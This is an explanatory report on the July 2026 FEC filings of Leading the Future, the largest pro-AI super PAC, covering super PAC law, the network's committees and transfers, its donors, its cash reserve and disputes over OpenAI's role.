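# Leading the Future's July 2026 filing: what the largest pro-AI super PAC held, where its money went and what it achieved

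## What Leading the Future is and how a super PAC works

Leading the Future, the largest US super PAC promoting the development of artificial intelligence (AI), had about $31.5 million on hand on June 30, 2026. By then it had sent $10 million each to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Axios took the figures from the committee's July report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects and publishes federal campaign finance reports.

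A super PAC is a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It mostly buys advertising that openly supports or opposes a candidate. The legal term for this uncoordinated spending is "independent expenditure."

### The law

Super PACs have existed since 2010, when two court rulings nine weeks apart removed two restrictions on funding such advertising. Before that, a committee running it could take no more than $5,000 a year from any one person, and corporations and labor unions could not pay for it from their general funds.

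Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, wanted to pay cable companies to offer its film about Hillary Clinton for free during the 2008 primaries, but feared that the ban on corporate election spending covered the film. On January 21, 2010, the Supreme Court went well beyond the question of the film and struck down the ban itself. It held that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption", according to the FEC's summary of the case. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) explains the reasoning, which dates back to *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976): an advertisement made without coordinating with the candidate may be less useful to the candidate and is less likely to be payment for a favor. Corporations still may not give money to candidates, and the disclosure rules remained in place.

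SpeechNow.org was a group of individuals who wanted to pool their money for independent advertising, and some wanted to give more than the $5,000 limit. On March 26, 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. extended the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Citizens United* to such gifts. Only a danger of corruption can justify a limit on gifts. If independent spending poses no such danger, neither do gifts to a group that only spends independently, so the limit has no justification. The court did uphold the duties to register and report, the FEC notes, and those duties are why the July report exists. A trial court had earlier disagreed, before *Citizens United* was decided. It pointed to nominally independent groups in the 2004 elections that had close ties to the parties and that it thought were well placed to trade in "the sale of access".

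The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* says that individuals, corporations, unions and other political committees may give to super PACs without limit. Because political committees are included, Leading the Future could lawfully pass $20 million to its affiliates. Foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations may not give. If a super PAC plans an advertisement together with a campaign, the advertisement counts as a contribution to that campaign, which super PACs may not make. On June 30, 2026, the last day of Leading the Future's reporting period, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates, as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains. The decision applies only to parties, as JURIST's *Supreme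 Court strikes down caps on political party spending with candidates* points out, and does not change the limits on super PACs.

A candidate's own campaign has much tighter limits on contributions. In 2025–2026, one person may give it $3,500 per election, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits*, or $7,000 if the candidate runs in both a primary and a general election. But candidates control how their campaigns spend the money, which they may not do with a super PAC's money.

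A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after a section of the tax code, is a tax-exempt advocacy group that generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly. Citizens United was one. Such groups can spend on politics with few filing requirements, as Molly White explains in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend on the midterms*. White is a critic of the cryptocurrency industry who tracks its political money, and her work is relevant because the AI network's design comes from that industry.

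### Founders and aims

Leading the Future registered in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) described it that month as a $100 million network whose first backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. The strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the group. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital firm that has worked for over half of the Republican leadership in Congress. Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York, both Democrats.

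Leading the Future's launch release (reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership*, 2025) described the group as the AI industry's first comprehensive, bipartisan effort to elect "pro-innovation candidates at scale". The group promised to oppose policies that stifle innovation or let China take the lead in AI, as well as the people who support them. It planned to begin work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, placed the group close to David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who favored light regulation.

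The release doesn't explicitly call for Congress to overrule the states, but that aim soon became clear. In October 2025, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that AI leaders feared overregulation by individual states and wanted uniform federal guidelines instead. *Leading the Future*, a profile in White's publication Citation Needed, describes the network's main goal as a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules.

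Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, in this case state rules on AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the industry's argument that 50 different regimes would slow development and give China an edge. Developers generally offer the same model nationwide, so a strict rule in one large state can affect users in every state. President Trump made a similar complaint in November 2025, when he called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, Gizmodo reported. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress argue for a national law mostly on other grounds. They credit California, New York and Illinois with serious work on transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection, but want a national law because the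 risks cross state lines and rules for such a technology have to outlast changes of party.

Opponents of preemption argue that states should be free to act while Congress has not. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the fear of a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality" because the states that have acted are building structures that increasingly work as national standards, while members of Congress fight over preemption instead of writing a framework. If that is right, counting 50 sets of state rules greatly overstates the burden on developers. A supporter of preemption could agree and still object that a few state legislatures are then setting policy for people who never voted for them. QuitGPT, a harsher critic that urges people to boycott ChatGPT, objects in *Bleeding the Future* that a ban on state AI laws would remove protections against child sexual abuse and identity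 fraud. It attributes the attempt at such a ban to the super PAC's donors, not to the super PAC.

Much of the disagreement is about what the federal law would contain. Congress could set minimum rules and let states go further, which many opponents of preemption could accept. It could also bar states from going further, which is what preemption usually means in this debate. In that case, "one national framework" could describe either demanding federal rules that replace state oversight or almost no rules, which would amount to deregulation.

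### The committees

The Leading the Future network consists of several legally separate bodies. Besides those in the table it includes committees for state elections.

| Body | Legal form | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Lead committee; raises most of the money and passes it on |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Supports and opposes Democrats |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Supports Republicans |
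| Building the Future | Super PAC | Supports candidates who favor data centers |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Issue advertising and organizing |

The lead committee holds the headline sum but does not run the advertising. As of early June 2026 it had made no independent expenditures, according to the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, a database kept by Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI. Voters in a Democratic primary therefore see the name Think Big on an advertisement, and Republicans see American Mission. The committees' leadership overlaps. According to a complaint to the FEC by the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026), Vlasto, who helps run the lead committee, is also Think Big's treasurer, and Britney Gonzalez is American Mission's.

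Building the Future came last and began running advertisements in mid-October 2026. By December 1, Transformer had recorded about $2.5 million in spending by the group, all of it supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Build American AI dates from October 2025 and, as a nonprofit, does not have to name its donors.

### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future took its plan from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Fairshake's two affiliates, Defend American Jobs for Republicans and Protect Progress for Democrats, were already spending on congressional candidates in Texas early in 2026. Vlasto was Fairshake's spokesman before his role at Leading the Future, and Andreessen Horowitz has funded both super PACs. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected*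 (2026) describes the AI donors as drawing on crypto's success in the 2024 elections.

Fairshake keeps a large, publicly visible reserve. The group and its affiliates entered 2026 with more than $193 million, nearly $60 million more than they had spent in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026). It also backs allies in both parties. In Michigan's 2024 Senate race, it spent more than $10 million supporting the Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, even though her Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had dropped his earlier hostility to Bitcoin. Rogers lost. White thinks Fairshake chooses its races with its reputation in mind. It largely left alone Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's best-known critics, probably because her seat looked unwinnable and the group needed to appear effective. If so, a high win rate partly reflects which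 races the group chose, as well as the effect of its spending.

The best-known target of these few but highly visible attacks was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman who ran for the Senate in California in 2024. Fairshake spent more than $10 million against her. Charles Duhigg (2024), in the New Yorker's *Silicon Valley, the New Lobbying Monster*, described television advertisements that called her a "bully" and never mentioned cryptocurrency. She finished third in the primary with 15 percent of the vote. Duhigg credits the advertisements with a clear effect, but that is hard to establish from one crowded primary with other strong candidates. People familiar with Fairshake told him that its supporters did not much care about Porter and that the group meant to do more than damage her. The audience for such a campaign would naturally be other politicians who might take a similar position.

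### Why unspent money might matter

In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, the economists Chamon and Kaplan (2013) explain how a reserve could influence lawmakers without being spent. They start by asking why campaign contributions are so small compared with the value of the policies they supposedly buy. By an official estimate, the federal sugar program was worth over $1 billion to the sugar industry in 1998, yet the industry's PACs gave only $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle.

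Their model has two candidates and an interest group that cares about one policy and not about who wins. Voters dislike the policy, but campaign spending also sways them. The median voter, whose ballot decides the race, chooses candidate 1 over candidate 2 when

b + ε + W(τ₁) − W(τ₂) + m₁ − m₂ > 0

Here b is the electorate's average leaning toward candidate 1 and ε is a random shock to opinion. Each τ is the amount of the group's policy that a candidate promises, W is the (negative) value voters put on it, and each m is a candidate's campaign money. Only the difference between m₁ and m₂ enters the sum, so a dollar given to the opponent hurts a candidate as much as a dollar given to the candidate helps. A group can therefore buy a candidate's support by promising not to fund the opponent.

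Suppose the group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and says it will give $10,000 to her opponent if she refuses to support the group. Refusing would leave her $12,000 worse off relative to her opponent, so she behaves as if the group had offered her that much. The weaker candidate also has a reason to cooperate, because if he refuses, the group can give her $10,000 instead of $2,000. Cooperating is therefore worth $8,000 to him. In total, $2,000 of spending has the influence of $20,000, but only the $2,000 appears in the public record.

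Chamon and Kaplan tested the model on contributions in House elections from 1984 to 1990. As the model predicts, PACs without a party allegiance very rarely gave to both candidates in the same race and gave mainly to candidates who were going to win easily. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that threats caused the pattern, and the data cover capped gifts to candidates, decades before super PACs existed. The theory arguably applies more strongly now. In the model, a legal limit on gifts also limits the threat, but *SpeechNow.org* removed any such limit for money that goes through independent groups, and few House candidates could match even a third of $31.5 million.

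A super PAC cannot legally negotiate terms with a candidate, so it has to make any threat to spend against one publicly. A large balance in an FEC report would convey that threat, as would the memory of what happened to Porter. Leading the Future gives a friendlier account of its reserve. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt told Axios in July that the money would go on "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". The two accounts are hard to tell apart from financial records alone, because a threat leaves no expenditure whether it works or goes unnoticed.

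The model also has only one interest group, whereas Leading the Future's network had a rival, Public First, with its own money. And it assumes that the group's money always helps the candidate who gets it. QuitGPT wants to make that assumption false. With a coalition of more than 50 organizations, it asks politicians to pledge to reject Leading the Future's support. A candidate cannot turn down an independent expenditure, because the committee does not need the campaign's consent and may not seek it, but the candidate can disown it. If enough voters come to hold such advertising against the person it praises, candidates will have little reason to fear that it will go to an opponent.

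## What the periodic reports show: cash, transfers and the balance after July

The headline figure from July comes from one line of FEC Form 3X, where a super PAC reports how much money it took in, paid out and had left. In an election year, Leading the Future files the form every quarter, with extra reports shortly before and after the general election. Each report starts with the previous report's closing balance, so together they form a continuous account from the committee's start in August 2025.

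### How to read the form

The form begins with a summary page. Line 6(b) is the cash at the start of the period, line 6(c) is everything received, line 7 is everything paid out and line 8 is the cash at the end. The FEC calls any payment a "disbursement", whatever it was for. The lines fit together in one sum:

opening cash + receipts − disbursements = closing cash

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January through March gives these figures:

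$39,271,171.77 + $25,225,222.23 − $13,351,523.72 = $51,144,870.28

The later pages divide the receipts and payments by kind. A single $25 million contribution from Andreessen Horowitz made up nearly all the receipts, and the other $225,222.23 was bank interest. The payments were:

| Line | Kind of payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Operating costs | $351,523.72 |
| 23 | Think Big and American Mission, $5 million each | $10,000,000.00 |
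| 24 | Independent expenditures | $0.00 |
| 29 | American Mission Florida, a state committee | $3,000,000.00 |
| 31 | Total | $13,351,523.72 |

More than 97 percent of the outgoing money went to other committees in the network, and none of it bought advertising directly. Leading the Future reports the money for its two federal arms on line 23 of the form, as contributions to other political committees, and reports zero on line 22, which is for transfers to affiliated committees. News reports call these payments transfers, which is fair because the money had only moved from one account in the network to another.

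The operating costs were small for a committee with $51 million. Nearly four-fifths of them, about $279,000, went to Prusik Partners, a consulting firm in Henderson, Nevada, for strategy, communications, management and legal fees. Most of the rest paid for insurance and help with FEC compliance.

The right-hand column of the summary page counts from January 1, not from the start of the two-year election cycle, so the April report shows $25.2 million raised in that column, although the committee had raised $75.5 million since August. Lines 9 and 10 list debts owed to the committee and by it. Both were zero on March 31, so the committee reported no unpaid bills to subtract from its $51.1 million balance.

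The figures in the committee's first report, which covers August 15 to the end of 2025, also add up. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for that period shows an opening balance of zero, receipts of $50,310,579.36, disbursements of $11,039,407.59 and a closing balance of $39,271,171.77, which matches the opening balance in the next report. The committee paid $5 million to each of the two arms, $500,000 to the nonprofit Build American AI and about $539,000 in operating costs, including $89,000 for polling.

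Readers can also use the sum to catch errors in press coverage. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported in January that Leading the Future gave "$5 million each" to Think Big, American Mission and Build American AI. Those gifts would total $15 million, about $4 million more than the committee paid out for all purposes. The itemized page lists $500,000 for Build American AI, the nonprofit.

### The July report

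Together with the March balance, the two figures that Axios took from the July report ($31.5 million left, $20 million sent to the two arms) are enough to work out roughly what else happened in the quarter:

$51.14 million − $20 million = $31.14 million

The reported balance is about $0.35 million higher, so apart from the $20 million, the committee took in only that much more than it paid out between April and June. This net figure alone doesn't rule out a large contribution that the committee passed on within the same quarter. But in December, Citation Needed still put the lead committee's contributions at $75.1 million, exactly the sum of the $50.1 million it received in 2025 and the $25 million from February. Any new contributions after March must have been small or missing from that tally.

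If interest and operating costs continued at about the first quarter's pace, they would not explain the $0.35 million increase. Interest would have added around $0.25 million and costs would have taken away $0.35 million, so nearly half a million dollars must have come from some other source, perhaps refunds or minor gifts. That amount is trivial next to $31.5 million, but only the itemized lines would help identify its source.

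The fall from $51.1 million to $31.5 million was thus almost entirely a movement of money inside the network. It was also the largest such movement up to then. These are the lead committee's payments to the rest of the network, as far as its reports, Axios and Think Big's receipts establish them:

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 9, 2025 | Build American AI | $0.5 million |
| December 15, 2025 | Think Big and American Mission | $5 million each |
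| February 24, 2026 | Think Big and American Mission | $5 million each |
| March 4, 2026 | American Mission Florida | $3 million |
| April–June 2026 | Think Big and American Mission | $10 million each |
| July 1–October 14, 2026 | Think Big | $4.5 million (inferred) |

### What cash on hand leaves out

By June 30, the lead committee had given Think Big and American Mission $20 million each, and outside donors had given the two another $750,000 in total. The headline balance excludes this $40.75 million, though part of it was still unspent. An earlier version of the Citation Needed page, from around the start of July, put the network's independent expenditures at $24.7 million. On those figures, the two arms could have held up to about $16 million, and the whole network up to about $47.5 million, about 50% more than the headline balance.

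The real sum was probably lower, because the arms had overheads and seem to have paid for some advertising long before it ran. On August 21, Think Big (2026) reported $215,803.23 of direct mail and $100,000 of television advertising for Daniel Koh, a Democrat running for the House in Massachusetts. Both entries also list the date February 27, 2026, which is probably when Think Big paid. If so, the money left its account almost six months before the public record linked it to a candidate, and in between it was neither cash on hand nor a reported independent expenditure.

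Conversely, a committee may reserve television time for October and pay later. Until it pays, the money still counts as cash on hand, although the committee has already decided how to use it. Line 10 would show an unpaid bill, but not necessarily a reservation that the committee could still cancel. A June balance is therefore an imperfect guide to how much money the committee had left to allocate.

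The federal reports also exclude pledges. In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The federal reports to March 31 show about $76 million from outside the network, including interest. The other $64 million or so might have been unpaid pledges, money given to Build American AI, which does not file these reports, or money that went directly to state committees. If most of it was pledged to the federal super PACs, donors had still not paid it by the time of Citation Needed's December total. The announcement and the filings can both be accurate, because the filings cover only money that the super PACs had received.

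Balances are also a poor way to compare the network with its rival, Public First. On June 30, Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million between them, according to Axios' July figures, so Leading the Future's lead committee alone had 15 times as much. But Public First has a nonprofit, Public First Action, which gave nearly $10 million to one of those super PACs during the quarter. The $2.1 million excludes the nonprofit's own reserve, which could refill the super PACs' accounts at short notice. The industry side was probably still much richer, though by less than the reported balances suggest.

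### The balance after July

Three more periodic reports cover the rest of the campaign. The October quarterly report runs to September 30, the pre-election report to October 14 and the post-election report to November 23. The FEC released the post-election reports on December 3, so accounts of the network's cash written in election week relied on figures that ended on October 14 at the latest, or on estimates made from them.

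Think Big's account is the clearest for this period. By October 14 it had raised $25.03 million and spent $23.09 million, leaving $1.94 million, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Leading the Future provided $24.5 million of the money raised. It had sent $20 million of that by the end of June, so it must have sent the other $4.5 million between July 1 and October 14.

The best October figure for the whole network is $34 million, from an Intercept analysis of FEC records by Matt Sledge, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The analysis also found that the network had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by October 26.

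A much lower figure appeared a week later. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, citing WIRED, reports that Leading the Future ended the cycle with "just over $20M in the bank", and applies this figure to the whole network. WIRED also put the network's spending on the general election at about $10 million.

These figures are hard to reconcile if both describe the whole network. Even if all $10 million in general-election spending left the network's accounts after the October reports, $24 million would have remained. The remainder should have been larger still, because the network had made most of those expenditures by October 26 and had probably paid for some of them earlier. To get down to $20 million, the committees would have needed to pay out at least $4 million more in a few weeks on something other than federal advertising. They could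 have done so, for example by funding state committees or the nonprofit, but there is a simpler explanation.

The lower figure may describe only the lead committee, which has the same name as the network. The committee had $31.5 million on June 30 and then sent $4.5 million to Think Big, leaving $27 million. In December, February and the second quarter, it had given equal amounts to its two arms, Think Big and American Mission. If it did so again, American Mission also received $4.5 million, leaving the committee with $22.5 million. Overheads and any money for Building the Future would bring that closer to $20 million. This reading assumes the matching transfer to American Mission, but it would reconcile WIRED's figure with the Intercept's.

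| Date | Lead committee | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | $39.27 million | $49.6 million |
| March 31, 2026 | $51.14 million | More than $51.14 million |
| June 30, 2026 | About $31.5 million | Up to about $47.5 million (estimate) |
| October 2026 | About $22.5 million (estimate) | $34 million |
| Early November 2026 | Just over $20 million (the likelier reading of WIRED) | $24 million or more (estimate) |

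Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives the network total for December 2025. That total implies that the two arms had about $10.3 million at that point, nearly everything they had received, so the network had barely begun to spend when the election year started.

### Where the network's money went

In December, Citation Needed put the network's fundraising at $80.8 million and its independent expenditures at $37.6 million. Subtracting those expenditures and the $3 million for Florida would leave about $40 million, roughly twice WIRED's figure. Part of the gap comes from how Citation Needed counts receipts.

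The $80.8 million consists of $75.1 million for Leading the Future, $5.5 million for Think Big and $250,000 for American Mission. The FEC's table of super PAC receipts for 2025 also lists $5.5 million for Think Big. But only $500,000 of that came from outside the network, given by the investor Ronald Conway in 2025, NOTUS reported. Leading the Future transferred the other $5 million in December. Citation Needed therefore seems to have counted that $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to Leading the Future and again when Leading the Future passed it to Think Big. Around the start of July, its page showed $75.8 million, which is the total without the transfer.

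Adding up the receipts of related committees can count the same money twice. Think Big's $25.03 million and the lead committee's $75.5 million add up to more than $100 million, but about $76 million is a more accurate total for the whole network.

With that correction, the account looks like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions from outside the network | $75.85 million |
| Lead committee's interest to March 31 | $0.44 million |
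| Independent expenditures | −$37.6 million |
| American Mission Florida | −$3.0 million |
| Build American AI | −$0.5 million |
| Lead committee's operating costs to March 31 | −$0.9 million |
| Cash that should remain | About $34.3 million |

The result is close to the Intercept's $34 million only by coincidence. The Intercept's figure dates from October, before the network had finished advertising, while the table subtracts all advertising through the election. If the table were complete, the October balance would have been higher than $34.3 million.

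So the committees must have had other costs, and Think Big's account shows some of them. Think Big had paid out $23.09 million by October 14, but Transformer had recorded only $18.79 million of its independent expenditures by December 1. At least $4.3 million therefore went on something else. It may have gone on overheads, payments to state or local groups, or deposits that contractors never used, but the totals don't show which. Some of the difference could also disappear if Think Big amends its reports. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says its database collects new FEC filings every six hours and replaces old versions with amended ones.

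Subtracting the $4.3 million leaves about $30 million. The network probably finished the election with between $24 million and $30 million. The difference between those figures would be costs missing from the table, such as American Mission's overheads and the lead committee's payments after March. But if WIRED's figure covers the whole network, about $10 million of spending remains unexplained. In December, Citation Needed's page listed the network's remaining cash as $0, but this matches neither the page's own totals nor the press accounts and is most likely a gap in the data.

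It is also unclear who funded Building the Future. As of September 30, about two weeks before its advertising began, the committee had raised and spent nothing and had no cash, according to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026). The $2.5 million for the advertising must have arrived later, unless its contractors extended credit. The lead committee is the obvious source because Building the Future belongs to its network. If a new outside donor paid instead, the network raised more than $76 million and the estimates of its remaining cash are slightly too low. The post-election reports are the first to cover the weeks when the advertising ran, so the source should appear there as a receipt or a debt.

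### Whether the largest spending lay ahead

In July, Axios wrote that the latest filings suggested "the biggest spending may lie ahead" for AI groups, and that Leading the Future had significant room to expand before November. The lead committee's $31.5 million exceeded the network's independent expenditures to that point, and the two arms held additional money.

The network did not use most of that room. By June 22 it had spent $23.5 million, according to a tally from the research group OpenSecrets reported by the public radio station WYSU (2026). Citation Needed's total was $24.7 million around the start of July and $37.6 million in December. So the network spent about $12.9 million, roughly a third of the total, after the July balance. For the prediction to hold for Leading the Future, the network would have had to spend about twice as much in the second half of the year as it did.

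Axios's prediction was about AI groups in general, and it was no more accurate for them. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then cut back sharply on congressional races. Almost half of the primary money went into one New York contest, which was over by the end of June. The July reports came just after a burst of unusually heavy spending, and the large remaining balance made it easy to expect another.

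Sledge says the industry held back because it had discovered how unpopular it was. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on political money, told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public dislikes data centers and AI products. The timing fits this explanation, but balances cannot show why a committee held back. A network that wanted to keep a visible reserve, as in Chamon and Kaplan's theory, would also have money left after the election. WIRED found that most of the general-election spending went to safe seats, which fits either explanation. Chamon and Kaplan found a similar pattern of giving to likely winners, but a safe seat is also where an unpopular donor can do its candidate the least harm.

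By WIRED's figure, Leading the Future kept at least $20 million in reserve, more than half of what its whole network had spent on independent expenditures. President Trump's super PAC finished an election with almost nothing left after spending $471 million, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026). In keeping a large reserve, Leading the Future was closer to its model, Fairshake, than to Trump's super PAC.

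## Who paid for Leading the Future and for its opponents

Four people gave almost all the money that Leading the Future has reported. Super PACs must list every donor who gives more than $200 in a year, and the lead committee's list is short. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The AI search company Perplexity gave the remaining $100,000.

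| Date | Who paid | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 | a16z Capital Management | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| August 22, 2025 | Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| September 12, 2025 | Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| September 12, 2025 | Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| Late 2025 | Ronald Conway | Think Big | $500,000 |
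| Late 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 |
| February 11, 2026 | a16z Capital Management | Leading the Future | $25 million |

NOTUS reported the gifts from Conway and from Lonsdale Enterprises, investor Joe Lonsdale's company. Leading the Future named both men among its main donors, but their money went directly to its two arms.

The Andreessen and Horowitz payments came from a16z Capital Management, a company in Menlo Park, California, rather than from the two founders in their own names ("a16z" is short for Andreessen Horowitz). Alongside each $25 million payment, Leading the Future lists $12.5 million for each founder, with the note "partnership attribution". Under FEC rules, a gift from a partnership, or from a limited liability company taxed as one, also counts as a gift from its partners. The attribution shows who is behind the company, but not whether the money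 came from the firm's profits or the founders' own fortunes.

Leading the Future received $50.1 million in 2025, but the contributions on its list for that year add up to $75.1 million because two entries repeat Andreessen Horowitz's gift under its founders' names. For the same reason, reports that the company gave $50 million describe the same money as reports that its two founders gave $25 million each.

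The two founders provided two-thirds of the lead committee's contributions and the Brockmans one-third. Hardly any new money followed. Leading the Future reported no donations for July through September, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said Conway regretted ever giving to the operation, according to the same article. The group presented itself as the voice of an industry but depended on very few people, and losing one of them could cost it a large part of its budget.

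### Brockman's second $25 million

Reports of another $25 million from the Brockmans can refer to two different sums. One is their 2025 gift to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump and is not part of the Leading the Future network. The couple gave that $25 million in the same two halves as their gift to Leading the Future, according to Gizmodo.

The Brockmans had pledged the other sum to Leading the Future but had not paid it by the end of September 2026. The super PAC had said that they would give $50 million in total, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told the New York Times that the second half would come by the end of March (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In June, Brockman wrote to OpenAI staff on Slack that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". He made no public announcement, and the change became widely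 known only when the Times reported it on September 30. Leading the Future had nothing to return, though headlines saying that he pulled or backed out of a donation could suggest a refund.

Employees criticized Brockman's first gift to Leading the Future as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation, the Wall Street Journal reported. Brockman told staff he felt terrible that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, credits the staff with making him back down.

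Staff pressure was probably a large part of the reason, as Brockman's own message suggests, but the timing means there may have been others. The payment was more than two months late when he wrote the message, and the tensest staff meeting on record took place in May, after the deadline. The Journal reported that Brockman also said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. According to Gizmodo's summary of an interview he gave to Wired, he said he had donated to encourage government support for AI at a time of bad press, but by June the super PAC was itself attracting bad press.

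### Announced totals and reported totals

From the start, Leading the Future announced totals well above those in its filings. The table compares each announced total with what outside donors had paid to the federal super PACs by then.

| Announcement | Announced | Paid to the federal super PACs |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $100 million | $25.1 million |
| January 2026, for 2025 | $125 million | $50.85 million |
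| April 2026 | More than $140 million | $75.85 million |

The Brockmans had not yet paid anything when Fortune (2025) reported the $100 million on August 26, 2025. That figure matches the total of the two main pledges if Andreessen Horowitz, like the Brockmans, had promised $50 million in two parts. This is only a guess, because Leading the Future has not published a breakdown.

The January announcement is easier to test because it included a cash balance. The network said that its super PACs and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left at year's end. The three super PACs held about $49.6 million of that, so around $20 million must have been in other accounts, such as those held by the nonprofit Build American AI or by state committees.

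The $125 million is much more likely to have included unpaid pledges than to have been paid in full. If donors had already paid all of it, the other bodies would have received about $74 million and spent around $54 million within a few months. But their best-known activity in 2025 was a $10 million campaign for federal preemption, which the network ran jointly. If $50 million of the total was pledged for 2026, the other bodies would have received about $24 million and spent only around $4 million, which is easier to believe.

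The April total supports this reading. Andreessen Horowitz paid its second $25 million in February, but the announced total rose by only about $15 million between January and April. If the January total had not already included that gift, the April total should have been at least $150 million.

The total announced in April was about $64 million more than the federal filings show. The Brockmans' unpaid $25 million is the only documented explanation for any of the difference, assuming the network counted it. No public record shows what made up the other $39 million or so, which could be any mix of further pledges and direct gifts to the nonprofit or to state committees. The nonprofit's annual tax filing should eventually show how much it raised. The lead committee's own payments to Build American AI and to its Florida committee do not explain the difference, because they came out of money already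 counted in the filings.

Combined totals for the whole industry have similar problems. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) used the groups' own figures to put the two main networks' fundraising at more than $200 million in July. It put their spending on House and Senate candidates at $44 million or more. The fundraising total includes money the groups may never spend on candidates, and it combines groups that were campaigning against each other.

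### Is Leading the Future "OpenAI-backed"?

News reports and critics often describe Leading the Future as backed by OpenAI, and the company objects to this. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026) said the company had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed the super PAC nor had "visibility into their operations". It added that no outside political group spoke for the company.

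FEC records support the claim that OpenAI did not fund Leading the Future, at least for the lead committee. OpenAI does not appear among the committee's donors through March, and the committee received almost no new money after that. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists OpenAI among developers and individuals that together gave over $180 million to AI super PACs and nonprofits. But that total also covers Anthropic, which funds Leading the Future's opponents, so it does not show that OpenAI paid Leading the Future.

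OpenAI's part in the founding is harder to dismiss. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, was one of several people who advised on creating Leading the Future, its two party arms and Build American AI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. People in AI policy circles also believe that he picked Josh Vlasto to help run it. Neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when Transformer asked, but that is weak evidence that it is true. OpenAI's spokeswoman confirmed that the founders had consulted Lehane and said he was not currently involved. Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on his political spending only "in a very general way". The June 1 post did not mention Lehane.

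The most direct challenge to OpenAI's account came from Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, which is part of the super PAC's network. On May 3, he texted Transformer that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, not him. The super PAC's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, replied that no part of the network, including its nonprofits, had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI also denied that it or the Brockmans had given to Build American AI.

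Leamer was well placed to know who paid for Build American AI, but he may have been speaking loosely and meant Brockman, whose money had reached the nonprofit through the lead committee. The nonprofit's donor list could settle the question, but the law does not require the group to publish it.

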